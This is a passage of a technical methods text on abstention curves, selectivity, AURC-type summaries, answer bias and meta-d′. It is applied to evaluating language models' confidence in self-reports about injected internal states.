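The model says "yes" in seven of the ten present cases and four of the ten absent ones, so S starts at 0.7 − 0.4, or 0.3. Keeping the most confident 80% drops ranks 17 to 20, which are three absent cases and one present case. The nine remaining present cases include all seven hits, and the seven remaining absent cases include two false alarms. S is then 7/9 − 2/7, or 0.49. The next table continues the calculation.

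| Coverage | Kept present | Kept absent | H | F | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 7/10 | 4/10 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 7 | 7/9 | 2/7 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 5 | 6/7 | 2/5 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 3 | 5/5 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 5/5 | 0/1 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 2/2 | 0/0 | undefined |

The perfect score at a coverage of 0.3 depends on a single absent case, because the present cases tend to have larger gaps and so are dropped later. At a coverage of 0.1, no absent cases are left, so F is undefined.

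### One cutoff or equal fractions

The table uses one cutoff for all cases, whatever their truth. The alternative is to sort the present and absent cases separately and drop the same fraction of each. For the same twenty cases, the results are:

| Coverage | S with one cutoff | H, equal fractions | F, equal fractions | S, equal fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 7/10 | 4/10 | 0.30 |
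| 0.8 | 0.49 | 7/8 | 3/8 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 5/6 | 2/6 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 4/4 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | undefined | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1.00 |

At a coverage of 0.3, the single cutoff keeps half of the present cases but only a tenth of the absent ones. The resulting S therefore combines a hit rate from moderately confident reports with a false-alarm rate from the single most confident absent case. Keeping the same fraction of each kind compares present and absent cases at the same point in their confidence rankings, and neither kind runs out before the other.

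The shift in the mix is common. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compares 18 methods of abstaining and measures the shift with a "minority coefficient", the rarer class's share of the kept cases divided by its share of all cases. The coefficient is 1 if the mix stays the same. On seven two-class datasets where the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the cases, it fell as coverage fell for 16 of the methods. Only two methods, both designed to preserve the ranking between the classes, held it near 1 when they dropped 30% of cases. In the twenty-case example, the coefficient for absent cases is 0.33 at a coverage of 0.3, even though the two kinds started in equal numbers. Experiments on self-reports can easily produce such a shift, since strong injections may cause large gaps and shams small ones.

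Dropping equal fractions requires knowing whether the state is present in each case. An experimenter knows this, but someone using the model to find out does not. The single cutoff therefore shows what a user would gain by ignoring hesitant reports, including the effect of the shift in the mix. Equal fractions are better for testing whether confidence tracks correctness within each kind of case. Both curves come from the same list of gaps, so there is little reason not to compute both.

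A user could also set separate cutoffs for "yes" and "no" reports, because she can see the reports even though she doesn't know whether they are correct. She still needs a way to choose the cutoffs. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, discuss this problem for programs that detect malicious Android apps. An earlier system, Transcendent, used labelled examples to choose a cutoff for each class. Herzog and colleagues instead use a single cutoff, chosen without labels. They reset it each month from the confidence scores of the previous six months, aiming to reject 400 apps a month. The number rejected can miss this target when the scores drift.

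In their tests, this kind of abstention lowered the F1 score of the accepted predictions for most classifiers. F1 combines the share of malware that a program catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. It doesn't count harmless apps that the program correctly passes, and harmless apps outnumbered malware nine to one. If the low-confidence predictions are mostly borderline detections, dropping them removes correct alarms along with false ones, and F1 can fall even as the error rate improves. Selectivity would weight correct "no" answers as heavily as correct "yes" answers, so it could change differently from F1 on the same predictions.

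### Ties, small remainders and empty cells

Two cases with the same |s| have no order, which matters when the cutoff falls between them. If ranks 9 to 12 are tied and the experimenter wants to keep ten cases, she has to choose arbitrarily which two of the four to drop. Sorting software often leaves tied cases in file order, so if the file lists all present cases first, absent cases will be dropped before present ones among the tied cases.

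Choosing at random is a better way to decide which tied cases to drop. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best rule for a fixed coverage keeps every case whose expected error is below some threshold, rejects every case above it, and accepts cases exactly at the threshold with a fixed probability. To avoid depending on one random draw, Herzog and colleagues give every case in a tied group the group's average error, which equals the average over all possible orders. That works for error rates, but for selectivity with a single cutoff, the number of absent cases kept also depends on the order. The safest approach there is to shuffle the tied cases many times and average the resulting values of S.

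Many ties come from rounding. Language models often run in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which rounds every probability above about 0.998 to 1. If the experimenter sorts by probability, all cases whose logits differ by more than about 6.2 tie, and these are the cases that should remain at low coverage. For this reason, Herzog and colleagues compute confidence from the difference between the logits. Logits can also tie, since bfloat16 values between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125, so it helps to compute the last layer in 32 bits.

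The curve also needs a lower limit on how many cases remain. When m cases of one kind are left, changing one report moves S by 1/m, which is 0.2 for five cases and 0.05 for twenty. Published limits vary. Herzog and colleagues leave out any month with fewer than 20 accepted apps, which removed 31 of 150 monthly results for one classifier. Other studies stop when 5% of the cases remain, or continue until only one is left. For selectivity, the limit should apply to the smaller of the two kinds, and the experimenter should set it before she sees the curve so that she can't stop at whichever point looks best.

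If one kind runs out, the curve has to end there. When no absent cases remain, a program that replaces 0/0 with zero will record a false-alarm rate of 0 and a selectivity equal to H. This looks like excellent performance on the plot, but only because there are no absent cases left that could produce false alarms.

### The curve for an unbiased model

Twenty cases give a jagged curve, but a simple mathematical model gives the smooth shape behind it. Suppose the gaps follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.5 for present cases and −0.5 for absent cases. This setup has no answer bias, because zero lies halfway between the two means.

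At full coverage, 69.1% of present cases and 30.9% of absent cases have a positive gap, so S = 0.38. If we drop every case with |s| below 1, the remaining present cases are the 30.9% with a gap above +1, which are hits, and the 6.7% with a gap below −1, which are misses. That leaves 37.5% of the present cases, and 82% of those (0.309/0.375) are correct. Absent cases are the mirror image, so F is 18% and S rises to 0.64.

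In general, let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a cutoff t,

c = Φ(0.5 − t) + Φ(−0.5 − t)

S = [Φ(0.5 − t) − Φ(−0.5 − t)] / c

| Cutoff on \|s\| | Coverage | Correct among kept | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 1.50 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 2.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

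Because of the symmetry, a single cutoff and equal fractions give the same curve here. S rises steadily because reports with larger gaps are more often correct. At a gap of x, the present cases' bell curve is exp(x) times as high as the absent cases' curve. With equal numbers of each kind, a report with this gap is therefore correct with probability 1/(1 + exp(−|x|)). This probability is 50% for a gap near zero, 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2.

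The gain requires dropping most of the trials. Of 100 trials, about 38 remain when S reaches 0.64, and about seven when it reaches 0.83. The rise also depends on the symmetry around zero. With a bias, the curve can be flat or fall, as the next section explains.

### Kept cases against dropped cases

Suppose the experimenter drops equal fractions of present and absent cases. The overall hit rate is then a weighted average of the hit rates in the kept and dropped groups:

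H(all) = c × H(kept) + (1 − c) × H(dropped)

The same equation holds for F. Subtracting one from the other gives

S(all) = c × S(kept) + (1 − c) × S(dropped)

and subtracting both sides from S(kept) gives

S(kept) − S(all) = (1 − c) × [S(kept) − S(dropped)]

So the curve moves away from its starting value only if the kept and dropped cases differ in selectivity. In the twenty-case example, keeping 60% of each kind gives S(kept) = 0.5. Among the dropped cases, the model says "yes" in two of four present cases and two of four absent ones, so S(dropped) = 0. The formula gives a rise of 0.4 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.5. In the bell-curve example, the kept half has a selectivity of 0.59 and the dropped half 0.18.

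Because of the factor (1 − c), the right-hand end of an abstention curve usually changes little. When the experimenter drops a tenth of the cases, the curve moves by only a tenth of the difference between the kept and dropped groups. Since S lies between −1 and 1, the curve can't move by more than 0.2, and a small movement at 90% coverage may hide a large difference. Comparing the two groups directly shows the full difference, with the further advantage that they share no cases. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) also examines the rejected cases, proposing a "rejection quality" based on the ratio of correct to incorrect predictions among them.

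With a single cutoff the identity fails for selectivity, because the kept fraction differs between present and absent cases. At 60% coverage in the twenty-case example, it would predict a rise of 0.21, but the actual rise is 0.16. For plain accuracy it holds under any way of dropping cases:

accuracy(kept) − accuracy(all) = (1 − c) × [accuracy(kept) − accuracy(dropped)]

This makes it possible to work backwards from published results. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) tests a new confidence measure with four language models on nine benchmarks, which cover exam questions, programming, images and tasks for AI agents. The model first states its confidence in an answer. The system then finds 50 similar earlier tasks on which the model stated about the same confidence, and calculates its success rate on them. Finally, the model sees part of that record and states its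 confidence again, and the system averages this second statement with the success rate.

Dropping the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.8 percentage points. The gain equals the fraction dropped times the accuracy gap between kept and dropped answers, so the kept answers must have been about 48 points more accurate on average. The largest gain was on AppWorld, an agent benchmark, where Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 80.5% to 89.2%. These figures imply that only about 2% of the dropped answers were correct. The result was close to the maximum of 89.4% (0.805/0.9), which would have required every dropped answer to be wrong.

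Zhang and colleagues note that the largest gains came with the strongest models. This is partly because a model's original accuracy limits how much it can gain. If at least a tenth of the answers are wrong, the best possible accuracy after dropping a tenth is the original accuracy divided by 0.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only 25% of the AppWorld tasks, so it could gain at most 2.8 points.

Dropping more cases shows more of how well confidence ranks the answers. On the four reasoning benchmarks, the most confident tenth of answers was 98% correct and the least confident tenth was 28% correct. The least confident fifth contained half of all the errors, compared with 45% when the system used only the model's first stated confidence. These results show what an abstention curve looks like on ordinary tasks when confidence tracks correctness. They are not a fair benchmark for raw logit gaps on self-reports,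 because the confidence measure used a graded record of the model's past work.

### One number for the whole curve

Papers often reduce the curve to one number so that they can compare methods. The most common choice is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. Let R(j) be the error rate among the j most confident of n cases. The area is the average of R(j) over all values of j:

AURC = (1/n) × [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(n)]

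Lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the error rate to expect if someone picks the coverage uniformly at random. An equivalent formula adds up the errors one by one, giving the error at rank k the weight

(1/n) × [1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n]

An error in the most confident case counts at every coverage, while an error in the least confident case counts only when all cases remain. With 20 cases, the first error weighs 72 times as much as the second. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, use these weights as rewards in training language models, because a reward for calibration wouldn't guarantee a good ranking.

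The area under the curve depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its confidence ranks its answers, which matters most when comparing two models. If a model makes errors at rate r and its confidence is useless, the expected area is r. If its confidence is perfect, with every correct answer ranked above every wrong one, the area for a large sample is r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). A model with 5% errors and useless confidence therefore scores 0.05. A model with 35% errors and perfect confidence scores 0.07, which is worse. Anyone who read the area as a measure of how well confidence tracks correctness would wrongly choose the first model.

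One attempted remedy is to subtract the area of the ideal ranking, which gives the excess area or e-AURC. As Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, point out, the excess still depends on accuracy. Useless confidence gives an excess of 0.05 at an error rate of 5%, but 0.28 at an error rate of 35%. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, go a step further and divide the excess by its value for random ordering:

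relative AURC = (AURC − ideal area) / (random area − ideal area)

This gives 0 for an ideal ranking and 1 for a random one, whatever the accuracy. They needed it because their model's first choice was right only 13% of the time when identifying molecules from mass spectra. With so many errors, the plain area can only vary between about 0.60 and 0.87. On the relative scale, the gap between the two best candidates scored 0.44 and the probability of the best candidate scored 0.37. Several measures of uncertainty taken from an earlier step in the calculation scored above 0.9, barely better than chance.

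Traub and colleagues object to the heavy weight on confident errors and propose a generalised area, AUGRC. It averages the number of errors kept, divided by the number of all cases instead of the number of kept cases. In other words, it multiplies R by the coverage before averaging, so low coverages count for less. The generalised area has a simple meaning. Draw two cases at random and use the second one's confidence as the cutoff. AUGRC is the chance that the first case is wrong and survives. Splitting this by whether the second case is right or wrong gives

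AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

where a is the accuracy and AUROC is the pairwise measure of how well confidence ranks correct reports above wrong ones. The formula keeps accuracy and ranking apart, although the final number still combines them.

The weights make a large difference in small samples. The next table gives all the summaries for the twenty cases above, before and after the error at rank 7 swaps places with the correct report at rank 1.

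| Summary | Original order | Error moved from rank 7 to rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.171 | 0.294 |
| Excess over the ideal ranking | 0.093 | 0.215 |
| Relative AURC | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| AUGRC | 0.116 | 0.131 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Moving one error makes the relative area look close to useless, while the AUROC falls only modestly. Which behaviour is better depends on the purpose. Herzog and colleagues keep the excess area as their main measure because a malware analyst would miss confident errors, though AUGRC ranked their classifiers in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.91). Traub and colleagues found that AUGRC substantially changed the order of methods on five of six datasets. In a study of self-reports with a few dozen trials, a measure that can more than double because of one report seems a poor choice for the main result, even if confident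 errors matter most.

The AUROC of confidence for correctness has the opposite weakness, because it does not measure accuracy. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) took an image classifier with an accuracy of 95.3% on 10,000 test images and turned 300 of its least confident correct answers into errors. This lowered its accuracy to 92.3% and did not improve it at any coverage. But its AUROC rose from 93.7% to 98.1%, because most of its errors now had very low confidence. The AURC correctly worsened, by 38%.

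The measures can't conflict so badly when two sets of reports are equally accurate. Ding and colleagues prove that, at equal accuracy, one risk-coverage curve is at least as good as another at every coverage if and only if its ROC curve, the curve whose area is the AUROC, is also at least as good at every point. The AUROC is therefore safest for comparing two confidence measures, such as the logit gap and stated confidence, on the same reports.

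This AUROC is also easy to confuse with the one that compares the signed gaps of present and absent cases. In the bell-curve example, the signed gap separates present from absent cases with an AUROC of 0.76, but the size of the gap separates correct from wrong reports with an AUROC of only 0.66. Papers should state which one they mean.

None of these summaries shows which kind of error remains. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compared a single model with an average of two models at sorting images of cervical cells into normal and abnormal. Averaging cut the AURC from 0.0045 to 0.0022, and 72.8% of the predictions could be kept before the first error appeared, compared with 18.3% for the single model. However, the averaged model missed 14 abnormal cells, while the single model missed 10. It made fewer errors in total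 only because it raised fewer false alarms. Similarly, in a test of self-reports, a model could get a better AURC while missing more injections. Separate curves for H and F would show this.

Pooling can distort the area too. Albzour and Lam split their images into five parts and rescaled the single model's confidence separately for each part. The five areas averaged 0.0045, but the area for all predictions pooled was 0.0072, partly because the pooled list mixed confidences on different scales. The same can happen when self-reports are pooled from several models, layers or prompts, whose gaps may differ in size for reasons unrelated to correctness. Sorting within each group and averaging the curves can avoid this, if each group has enough cases.

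## Why the curve rises, stays flat or falls

An abstention curve rises when a higher cutoff removes wrong reports faster than right ones, and falls when it removes right reports faster. Jones and colleagues worked out when each happens for ordinary classifiers. Their result explains most of the shapes a self-report curve can take, provided we apply it separately to present and absent cases.

### The signed margin

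To put right and wrong reports on one scale, give each report a signed margin. This is the size of the logit gap, counted as positive if the report is correct and negative if it is wrong. A gap of +2 gives a margin of +2 in a present case and −2 in an absent case. (Jones and colleagues measure confidence as half the log-odds, which is half the logit gap, so the ranking is the same.)

Let G(x) be the share of cases with a margin below x. At a cutoff t, the correct reports that remain are those with a margin above t, a share of 1 − G(t). The wrong reports that remain have a margin below −t, a share of G(−t). The accuracy of the kept cases is therefore

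A(t) = [1 − G(t)] / [G(−t) + 1 − G(t)]

Jones and colleagues write F for this distribution function, but F already stands for the false-alarm rate here.

In the unbiased bell-curve example, raising the cutoff from 1 to 1.1 removes 11% of the remaining correct reports and 18% of the wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 82.2% to 83.3%. The curve keeps rising as long as each small increase in the cutoff removes a larger share of the wrong reports than of the correct ones.

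### Starting above or below one half

Jones and colleagues call a distribution left-log-concave if the logarithm of G is concave to the left of the mean. This means that the left tail shrinks by a larger proportion with each equal step away from the mean. Bell curves and uniform distributions meet this condition, as does an equal mixture of two bell curves of the same width, however far apart they are.

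If the distribution of margins is symmetric and left-log-concave, the accuracy at full coverage provably determines the direction of the whole curve. Accuracy rises with every increase in the cutoff if it starts at one half or more, and falls otherwise.

When a single bell curve is centred above zero, the wrong reports beyond −t are further out in the tail than the correct ones beyond t, so they disappear faster as t increases, and accuracy rises. When the centre is below zero, the correct reports are further out, so accuracy falls. The condition is also necessary in the sense that a symmetric distribution must be left-log-concave if accuracy rises whenever the distribution is positioned so that accuracy starts at one half or above.

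Distributions with heavy tails can break the rule. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often. If the gaps follow a Cauchy distribution with centre 1 and scale 1, accuracy starts at 75%, rises to 77% at a cutoff of 1, and falls to 60% at a cutoff of 5, where 13% of cases remain. A model that occasionally produces very large gaps in either direction could have a curve like this.

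Real margins are rarely symmetric, so the paper extends the result to skewed distributions. If a symmetric distribution gives a rising curve, the curve still rises when the distribution is stretched towards confident correct reports. Likewise, a falling curve still falls when the distribution is stretched towards confident errors. The theorem does not cover cases where accuracy starts above one half but the distribution has a long tail of confident errors.

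Jones and colleagues trained classifiers on five datasets that each contain a misleading cue. They divided each dataset into groups by true label and cue and followed the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage. Three of the datasets show the range of outcomes.

| Dataset | Task | Worst group | Accuracy of that group as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person blond? | Blond men | Starts below 50% and falls |
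| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Waterbirds on a land background | Starts above 50%, rises, then falls |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | Usually "neither" pairs with a negation word | Rises from 65% to 75% at half coverage |

Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs in CelebA showed blond men, so the network could do well by treating maleness as evidence against blond hair. It probably made its most confident errors on the blond men who looked most masculine. The Waterbirds group had a left-skewed margin distribution, the combination that the theorem doesn't cover. In all five datasets, average accuracy rose as coverage fell, so a plot of the average alone would have shown no problem.

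### Present and absent cases as two groups

The theorem applies to a test of self-reports, with present and absent cases as the two groups. Selectivity (S) is the sum of their accuracies minus 1. If both groups have symmetric, left-log-concave margins and start with accuracy above one half, both accuracies rise, and so does S. If one group instead starts below one half, its accuracy falls while the other's rises, so S can rise or fall.

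When the reports carry no information, the gaps have the same distribution in present and absent cases. H and F then have the same expected value at every cutoff, so the expected selectivity is 0 at every coverage. This holds even for a model strongly biased toward "yes", because dropping its low-confidence answers raises H and F equally.

Plain accuracy can rise with the cutoff even when the model's answers carry no information about its own state. Suppose the state is present in nine cases out of ten, and the gaps have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 whether or not it is present. The model says "yes" 69% of the time and is right in 65% of cases. With a cutoff of 2, it says "yes" in 91% of the cases it still answers and is right in 83% of them.

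Selectivity has a smaller weakness when one cutoff applies to all cases. If an injection doubles every gap without changing its sign, the share of "yes" reports is still 69% in both groups, so S is 0 at full coverage. But a cutoff of 2 then drops a smaller fraction of the present cases than of the absent ones, which makes H 0.82, F 0.91 and S −0.09. Dropping equal fractions of each group keeps S at 0, because doubling the gaps doesn't change their order. If a curve starts near zero and then drifts away, the equal-fractions version is worth checking before explaining the drift.

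### How bias alone can reverse the curve

Answer bias moves the margins of the two groups in opposite directions. A bias towards "yes" makes reports in present cases more often correct and more confident. In absent cases, it makes correct reports less confident and wrong reports more confident.

The sensitivity, d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the centres of the gaps in present and absent cases. With d′ = 1 and a bias b, the centres are at b + 0.5 and b − 0.5. The next table gives S for four biases.

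| Bias b | S with all cases | S at a cutoff of 1 | S at a cutoff of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The model has equally good evidence in all four rows, but the curve's shape depends on how the bias compares with half of d′. Below that level, accuracy in both groups starts above one half and S rises. At that level, accuracy on the absent cases starts at one half and stays there, so S cannot exceed 0.5. Above it, accuracy on the absent cases starts below one half. Their confident reports are increasingly "yes", so F follows H towards 1 and S eventually shrinks towards zero. With a bias of 0.75, the curve is roughly flat down to half coverage and only then falls, so a flat curve doesn't imply uninformative confidence either.

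Here is the last row in more detail, together with the plain accuracy for equal numbers of present and absent cases.

| Cutoff | Coverage | H | F | S | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.933 | 0.691 | 0.242 | 0.621 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.974 | 0.759 | 0.215 | 0.657 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.991 | 0.822 | 0.169 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.999 | 0.915 | 0.084 | 0.824 |

Accuracy rises while selectivity falls. Readers who saw only the accuracy would conclude that the model's confidence tracks correctness, even though its confident reports separate present from absent cases less well than all its reports taken together.

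The curve rises because the mix of cases changes. The bias gives present cases larger gaps, so they make up 65% of the cases that remain at a cutoff of 1 and 81% at a cutoff of 2. A program that always printed "yes" would score 0.65 and 0.81 on the same cases, nearly as well as the model.

With equal numbers of each kind, the pooled margins are an equal mixture of two bell curves centred at 0.5 + b and 0.5 − b. This mixture is symmetric around 0.5 and left-log-concave, so the theorem implies that pooled accuracy rises in this model whatever the bias. The AUROC of confidence for correctness barely reveals the bias either, at 0.64 with a bias of 1 and 0.66 with none.

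Dropping equal fractions of present and absent cases holds the mix constant, but S still falls, from 0.24 to 0.20 at half coverage and 0.13 at one fifth. Subtracting the bias turns the curve into the rising one in the first row of the table of biases.

A falling curve is therefore weak evidence of poor self-knowledge until someone has looked at the two groups separately. If bias is responsible, one group's accuracy will start below one half and fall, while the other's will start high and rise. A bias towards "no" produces few false alarms and a hit rate that shrinks as coverage falls. This is a realistic worry because Hahami and colleagues measured a strong lean towards "no" in Llama 3.1 8B.

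### Confident errors and reversed reports

Subtracting a constant won't help if the errors come from one part of the data. Suppose the gaps centre on −1 in absent cases, +1 in four-fifths of present cases and −2 in the remaining fifth, perhaps because injecting certain concepts makes the model deny everything.

| Cutoff | Coverage | H | F | S | S without the odd fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
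| 1 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The curve rises and then falls. Among the present cases that remain at a cutoff of 3, 64% of the reports are wrong, and nearly all of the wrong reports come from the odd fifth. When that fifth is excluded, confidence tracks correctness very well.

Such subgroups are plausible in injection experiments. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, injected concepts ranging from sushi to justice into several open models and found that the detection rate varied widely between concepts. Differences in the layer and strength of the injection could also create subgroups. A separate curve for each subgroup would show the problem, though each may contain few cases.

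Some confident answers are marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. Jones and colleagues also trained classifiers with a method that minimises the loss on the worst group, so that all groups start at similar accuracies. This mostly removed the falling curves, but accuracy in two MultiNLI groups still dropped at low coverage. They inspected the 20 examples from these groups on which the classifier was most confident, and 17 were mislabelled.

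The generalised behaviour that Shenoy and colleagues found shows that trained behaviours carry the same risk. The ten or twenty most confident errors determine the result at low coverage, and reading them by hand takes little time.

Reports can also be systematically reversed, with "yes" more common in absent cases than in present ones. If d′ is −1 and there is no bias, S starts at −0.38 and falls to −0.64 at a cutoff of 1. When the gaps are equally spread in both groups, a constant bias can't produce this pattern, because even a large bias only shrinks S towards zero without crossing it.

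A curve that falls well below zero therefore needs a different explanation. The model may have misread a question about whether its activations are unaltered, the injection may push it towards "no", or someone may have swapped two columns in the data. TinyLlama's True/False gap on TruthfulQA in Phalod's study is an example of reversed confidence.

A reversed report still contains information about the state, so flipping every answer would turn the curve upside down and give a good detector. But an experimenter who decides to flip the answers after seeing the curve has fitted that rule to her data, and should test it on new trials. A user who believes the original reports will be misled, most often when the model is most confident.

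### Two curves that move apart

The difference between the abstention curves of two models, or two versions of one model, can grow as coverage falls even when neither is better at judging its own reports. The next table shows this for three models that differ only in sensitivity. All three are unbiased, have bell-shaped gaps of equal width and use the size of the gap as confidence.

| d′ | S with all cases | S at half coverage | S at one-fifth coverage | AUROC of confidence for correctness |
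|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The first two curves are 0.30 apart at full coverage and 0.33 apart at half, but only 0.24 apart at one fifth. The first and third are nearly 0.5 apart at full coverage and get steadily closer as coverage falls. Selectivity can't exceed 1, so the strongest model soon has no room to improve while the weaker ones are still improving. Whether the gap between two curves widens or narrows depends largely on how close each curve is to 1.

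Starting both models at the same selectivity, for example by giving the less sensitive one stronger injections, removes the ceiling problem. But if one of them is biased, the comparison means little until the bias is removed too. An S of 0.24 at full coverage can come from a model with d′ = 1 and a bias of 1, or from an unbiased model with d′ of about 0.62. At a cutoff of 1, S falls to 0.17 for the first model and rises to 0.44 for the second.

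Groups within one model raise a related difficulty because they share a cutoff. In MultiNLI, the worst group's accuracy was 12 percentage points below the second-worst's at full coverage (65% against 77%) and 20 points below at half coverage (75% against 95%). To judge whether abstention affects groups evenly, Jones and colleagues construct a reference that drops the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions as the classifier, but chooses them at random regardless of group.

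Suppose a test has two equally large sets of concepts, one with d′ = 1 and the other with d′ = 2, and no bias. The accuracies are 0.69 and 0.84 at full coverage. At a shared cutoff of 1, they rise to 0.82 and 0.96, and the difference shrinks slightly, from 0.15 to 0.13. The reference, which removes the same number of errors without favoring either set, would give 0.86 and 0.94, a difference of 0.08. Abstention therefore helps the weaker concepts, but less than the reference would.

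Jones and colleagues prove that this happens at every cutoff when the two groups' margin distributions have the same log-concave shape and differ only by a shift. Log-concavity here is a stricter version of the condition above. When the groups also differ in spread, the weaker group can match or beat the reference at every cutoff only if its margins are less spread out than the stronger group's. In the paper's simulations, the weaker group fell short of the reference under most settings.

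### What a rising curve does not show

A rise in selectivity, even with no bias and no odd subgroups, is weak evidence that the model can judge its own reports. The report and the confidence both come from the logit gap, so any noisy signal with its zero in the right place will produce a rising curve.

A noisy oven thermometer would pass the same test. If it is used to judge whether an oven is above 180 degrees, a reading of 230 will be right more often than a reading of 182, so ignoring the readings close to 180 would improve the accuracy of the rest. The thermometer doesn't estimate its own reliability. Accuracy improves only because noise is less likely to have moved a reading across 180 when the reading is far from it.

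In discussing introspection in general, Singh and colleagues distinguish first-order processing, which computes an answer, from second-order processing, which takes another of the system's own computations as its input. First-order evidence alone can make confidence track accuracy. They argue that reading something off a language model's hidden states is not enough for introspection in the strong sense, because every task the model performs uses those states. Classifying the sentiment of a review, for example, also requires reading hidden states but isn't considered introspection.

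Their demand may be stricter than some purposes require. An auditor who wants to know which reports to trust can use a rising curve whatever process produces it. But a claim that the model monitors itself needs evidence that separates the confidence from the report. Such evidence exists for people. Two people can be equally accurate while one person's confidence tracks accuracy much better than the other's, and disrupting certain prefrontal regions can impair confidence judgments without harming task performance.

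### Meta-d′, a measure built for this question

Psychologists call a decision the type 1 response and the confidence judgement about it the type 2 response. The AUROC of confidence for correctness is a type 2 measure, but *The future of metacognition research* (2024) notes that it still depends on how well someone does the task. In the extreme case, someone who performs at chance is right only by luck, so no amount of insight would let them tell which of their answers are correct.

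Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the sensitivity (d′) that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence data. Fleming and Lau explain that if the evidence for the decision follows two bell curves of equal width, and confidence uses all of that evidence, then d′ and the answer bias completely determine how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Each value of d′ gives its own type 2 ROC curve, and these curves don't overlap, so the experimenter can work back from the observed curve to meta-d′.

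Suppose an unbiased model has d′ = 2, but its stated confidence separates right from wrong reports with an AUROC of 0.66. In the table, an ideal model with d′ = 1 would have that AUROC, so meta-d′ is about 1. The ratio meta-d′/d′, often called the M-ratio, is therefore about 0.5, compared with 1 for an ideal model. About half of the signal available for the report is lost in the confidence judgement. A negative meta-d′ means that confidence is higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

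If confidence is |s| and the gaps are bell-shaped and equally spread, meta-d′ equals d′ by construction. With this measure of confidence, the ratio meta-d′/d′ therefore tests whether the gaps meet those assumptions and doesn't measure self-monitoring. The ratio becomes informative about self-monitoring when confidence comes from another source, such as a number the model states or a follow-up question. Kumaran found that stated confidence ranked answers less well than option probabilities did, and a ratio below 1 would indicate this kind of loss.

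A ratio above 1 would be more interesting, because it would mean that the model judged its confidence using evidence it hadn't used for the report. It still wouldn't prove that the model inspects its own report. When Phalod asked Qwen 7B to judge its own science answers, for example, the model could have done so by working out each question again. According to Singh and colleagues, behaviour alone can never settle whether a model inspects its own report. They ask for mechanistic evidence, such as an intervention inside the network that disrupts the confidence signal but leaves the report intact.

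Meta-d′ also depends on assumptions that self-report experiments may violate. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (2025) explains that it requires bell curves of equal variance, and tests alternatives based on information theory. An injection could easily violate this requirement by spreading the gaps out as well as shifting them. Fleming and Lau also assume that difficulty stays roughly constant, but injection studies often mix several strengths, layers and concepts. Finally, shifting standards for what counts as "confident" lower the ratio in the same way as extra noise in the evidence, so the cause can't be identified from a low ratio alone.

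Researchers dispute whether the M-ratio removes the effect of task performance. Guggenmos (2021) tested this in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, using a large public collection of confidence experiments with human participants. The M-ratio declined slightly as d′ rose. The other common correction, meta-d′ minus d′, declined about twice as steeply, and he advises against using it. In his simulations with moderate noise in the confidence ratings, the M-ratio also collapsed towards zero as d′ approached zero, even though the noise did not increase.

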